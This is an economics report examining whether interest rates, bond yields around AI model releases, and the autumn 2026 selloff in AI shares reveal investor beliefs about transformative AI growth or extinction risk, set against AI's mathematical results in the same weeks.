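Chow and colleagues also describe cases in which faster growth wouldn't raise rates. People might care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', or AI might keep inventing things so desirable that extra money never became less valuable to people as they grew richer. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

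### What low rates rule out

In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong about it. Anyone confident that transformative AI would come soon therefore had to explain why so many well-paid investors had missed it.

The evidence for the link between growth and interest rates comes from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Real interest rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. The differences in expected growth were ordinary, so applying the result to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond the data.

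Halperin repeated the argument in March 2026, when the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75%. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he says this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He thinks rates can rule out confident forecasts of 30% growth in the near future, but a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect from them. He also considers a rapid acceleration quite possible in the long run.

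A substantial minority chance of transformative AI would also be hard to detect. Suppose the 30-year real interest rate would be 3% without AI. The table shows how it would change if investors thought there was some chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in ten years and stay there, or that humanity will die out within 30 years.

| Probability | 30-year real rate if the event is a growth jump | 30-year real rate if the event is extinction |
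|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |

The effects are small because a bond's price averages over possible futures, and the futures in which people still need the money get most of the weight. Nobody knows to within half a percentage point what the real rate would be without AI, so a rate near 3% is compatible with a 10% or even a 20% chance of either outcome, but much harder to reconcile with a 50% chance.

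By the same arithmetic, Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would add about one percentage point to the ten-year real interest rate if all investors believed it. Chappell's estimate of 1% over a century would add about a hundredth of a point, too little to detect in the data.

### Nobody collects on the bet

Well-informed traders can get rich by correcting most mistakes in market prices, but not when the mistake is failing to account for human extinction. Someone who is sure that everyone will be dead in ten years can borrow $100,000 at a real rate of 3% and spend it, expecting never to repay it. They gain only a few years of extra spending if they are right, and will owe about $134,000 in today's money if they are wrong.

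A fund manager can't profit from a correct bet on extinction, because no clients would be left to pay for the returns. The manager could profit by betting against long-term bonds if other investors became afraid first. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about 26% of its price when its yield rises by one percentage point. But this bet depends on other investors' opinions, and it could lose money for years before those opinions changed.

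Comparing the prices of two investments doesn't show how likely investors think human extinction is. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that any two payments due on the same date are equally worthless if everyone is dead by then. Their relative price therefore depends only on the futures in which people survive. Extinction risk can still affect the general level of interest rates, but only if a great many people respond by saving less.

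The risk of a catastrophe that left survivors would lower real interest rates. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's income. With a γ of 1, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much after the disaster, so people would want safe savings, and the real rate would fall by about two points. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it by two points. Investors who saw a 2% yearly chance of each would accept an ordinary interest rate, even though they thought the world was in great danger.

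### Thirty model releases

Interest rates depend on many things, so it may be easier to look at how they change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If better AI made investors expect extinction or faster growth, yields should have risen.

Instead, bond yields at some maturities fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around AI model releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the decline began in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outsiders had already tried the model.

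To test whether this was chance, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured yields around those. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the drop was larger than chance would explain at maturities of five years and longer, and it stayed significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once (*p* = 0.039). With 30 days on either side, it was not significant after the correction (*p* = 0.132). The longer windows add up to more than 1,800 trading days in a period that contained about 800, so they overlap heavily and include much unrelated news.

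The researchers then sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction site. Forecasters moved their expected date for artificial general intelligence closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. The 2025 version by Andrews and Farboodi, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields, so the pattern held when another year was added. According to Andrews and Farboodi, however, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

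If the simple theory is right, good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or an economy so rich that money stops mattering. The implied changes are hard to believe. With a γ of 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points after all 30 releases, compared with American growth of only 2–3%. Alternatively, each release would have lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or 2.9 points in total. For the probability to fall that far, investors in November 2022 would have had to see at least a 59% chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years.

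Changes in extinction risk can't be the whole explanation, because the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due on the same date also moved relative to each other. Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations.

| Explanation | Why good AI news would lower yields | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal gains | Shareholders gain, while people who rely on wages fear for their jobs and buy safe bonds | Hard to test with bond prices alone |
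| Rich savers | Wealthy people receive most of the gains and save much of them | Same |
| Safer government debt | Growth brings in more tax, so the US government looks less likely to default | The price of insurance against default showed no clear response |

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron favour the government-debt explanation and reject the idea that investors have become more pessimistic about growth. Under all three explanations, investors can expect AI to be powerful and still accept lower interest rates. If any of these explanations is correct, the low rates that Chow and colleagues cite are weaker evidence against short timelines than they seemed in 2023.

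Investors seem to treat AI as important enough to affect the whole economy, since yields on bonds unrelated to AI move around the time of AI releases. But the fall in yields could mean that people expect prosperity, expect to lose their jobs, or have become less afraid of dying.

### The rise in real rates in 2026

Real rates then rose quickly. The ten-year rate began the year at 1.94% and dipped to 1.72% in late February, according to *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). Lange (2026) reported in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* that it was 2.95% by early December. The 30-year rate had risen less by the summer, from 2.63% in January (*30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026) to around 3% in August.

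The formula would give a one-point rise in the ten-year rate if investors had raised their forecast of growth by a point a year for the next decade, or if they had all gone from ignoring extinction to believing Hubinger. But bond investors had plenty of more ordinary reasons to demand higher rates.

Robertson (2026) lists several of these reasons in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. Large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. Investors also expected central banks to raise rates, and economic growth was fairly strong.

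AI can raise interest rates even if lenders doubt that it will work, because the companies that believe in it want to borrow. Their spending is evidence of their own beliefs. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 and planned to spend roughly double that in 2026. Companies spending that much risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so Wachter and Wachter infer that they expect a boom. People who buy government bonds are not betting on a boom in this way.

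The economist Robin Brooks thinks AI has little to do with the rise in long-term yields, even through borrowing. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) covers the week of the US midterm elections in early November, when AI shares fell sharply. If the AI boom had been holding up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen that week too. They didn't, so Brooks blames government debt.

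One week is a short test, and companies that had already sold bonds couldn't withdraw them. But the following days supported his view. The ten-year real rate rose from 2.63% on November 6 to 2.92% on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), while AI shares were still under pressure. It rose partly because investors lowered their inflation forecasts. JRJ, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the inflation rate implied by bond prices for the next ten years fell from 2.36% to 2.15% during November, as oil got cheaper, central banks sounded tougher and the selloff raised fears of a slowdown.

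Economists can't fully explain the longer rise in rates either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates put it about one percentage point higher in 2025 than in 2020. They added up its changes over three-day windows around AI releases, news about government budgets, and central bank meetings. The natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. Budget news accounted for perhaps a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings explained none of it. They call the rest a puzzle. Their data end before the rise of 2026, but if the best available methods can't explain the first increase, the second shouldn't be treated as a forecast about AI.

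### The selloff of autumn 2026

Share prices are even harder to interpret than interest rates. Extinction risk should lower them, since investors can't benefit from dividends after extinction. Faster growth could move them either way, because it raises both profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount those profits. Suppose a company's dividends grow as fast as the economy, ρ is 1% and γ is 2. The company is worth about 33 times its yearly dividend if growth is 2% a year, but only 20 times if growth is 4%.

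AI shares fell heavily in the autumn of 2026. According to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026), Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% from their record high on October 6 to November 20, while the Nasdaq fell 17.9%. Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value.

Bomey reports several causes. Investors doubted that companies could keep up their spending on AI, and credit was tightening. Midterm voters had overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centers, and both American parties were looking harder at chip exports. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had left his post over a personal scandal, and Reuters reported that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Nvidia had meanwhile announced strong results and raised its 2027 revenue forecast.

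None of these causes is a failure of an AI model. Investors may doubt the spending partly because they doubt what AI can do, but they could also doubt it because of interest rates, competition or the votes against data centers. Professional investors had turned cautious before the worst day. Lichtenberg cites a Bank of America survey in which fund managers cut their extra holdings of technology shares in November by more than in any month since 2006.

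Higher interest rates probably played a small part. In the example at the start of this report, a one-point rise in investors' required return lowered the value of a fast-growing share by 9%. The real rate rose by only about a third of a point in the first half of November, so it can't account for much of the 47.5% fall.

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. On November 19, the first day of trading, they briefly reached $115.10. The next day they fell 8.5% to $88.91, which was 23% below that peak. Nvidia fell 14% the same day, and the Nasdaq fell 5.3%.

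Huang returned on Monday, November 23, and Nvidia's shares rose 30% (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). The selloff resumed on Tuesday (CNA, 2026, *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes*), and Anthropic dropped below its offer price. On Wednesday Nvidia fell another 3.8% while Anthropic gained 1%. By the following Monday, when Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run, its shares were trading at nearly $99.

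Deutscher says that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $93 billion, not the $81.3 billion reported on the first day. The difference of about 15% is probably the extra allotment that banks may sell when demand is strong, which is usually that size. Investors put a record sum into an AI developer in the same week that they were selling off shares in the leading maker of its chips.

### What AI did in the same weeks

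On October 18, while Nvidia's shares were falling, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The proof also settled two other central conjectures in analysis, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day.

In early November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on certain problems. Its system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). AI was also used that month to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that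 had been open since 1859.

Companies also kept releasing models, including Moonshot (The Next Web, October), Anthropic (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*) and Alibaba (Bloomberg).

| Date in 2026 | AI shares | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Nvidia at its highest price | – |
| October 18 | Nvidia below its peak | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture |
| October 23 | Nvidia below its peak | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
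| Early November | AI shares fall after the midterm elections | Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture |
| November 9 | Nvidia below its peak | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | Huang resigns; the selloff speeds up | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max |
| November 19–20 | Anthropic goes public; Nvidia falls 14% in a day | – |
| November 23 | Nvidia rises 30% | – |
| During November | The Nasdaq falls 10% in one week | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

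Share prices are a poor measure of AI's abilities. Nvidia's share price nearly halved in seven weeks, then rose by almost a third on the day its leadership changed. Anthropic's shares went from $83 to $115, back below $83 and up to nearly $99 in less than two weeks, while its best public model stayed the same.

A falling share price doesn't show that AI has become less capable. Share prices respond to surprises, so if shareholders had expected AI to prove ten famous conjectures by November and it proved three, they would be right to sell even though AI had improved. They might also have decided that proofs in pure mathematics won't earn much money.

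The list of results is selective, because people hear about the problems AI solves but seldom about those it fails to solve. A few famous proofs could appear even if progress were slowing in the areas that matter most for danger, such as long tasks in the real world. The models that companies released or used in October had also been in training long before the selloff, so their results can't show whether lower share prices will slow the development of later models.

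Even so, direct results should count for much more than prices. The person in an earlier example saw a 40% chance that AI progress was stalling. If a crash like this one is twice as likely when progress has stalled, their estimate rises to 57%. If a run of results like the one in the table is only a tenth as likely when progress has stalled, their estimate falls from 57% to 12%. These numbers are invented, and a reader who finds the proofs less impressive would use a factor smaller than ten. But the proofs would have to be very weak evidence for share prices to outweigh them.

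The seven weeks are only one case, and they included an election, a scandal and a record share sale. Andrews and Farboodi's study of 30 releases is a better test, and it also covered shares. Neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 responded clearly, whether forecasters had treated a release as good news or bad. The method could miss a modest effect because Nvidia's price swings widely for other reasons. A study would be more decisive if researchers chose their measures of capability in advance, included the tests that AI systems failed, and tracked those measures through several rises and falls in the market.
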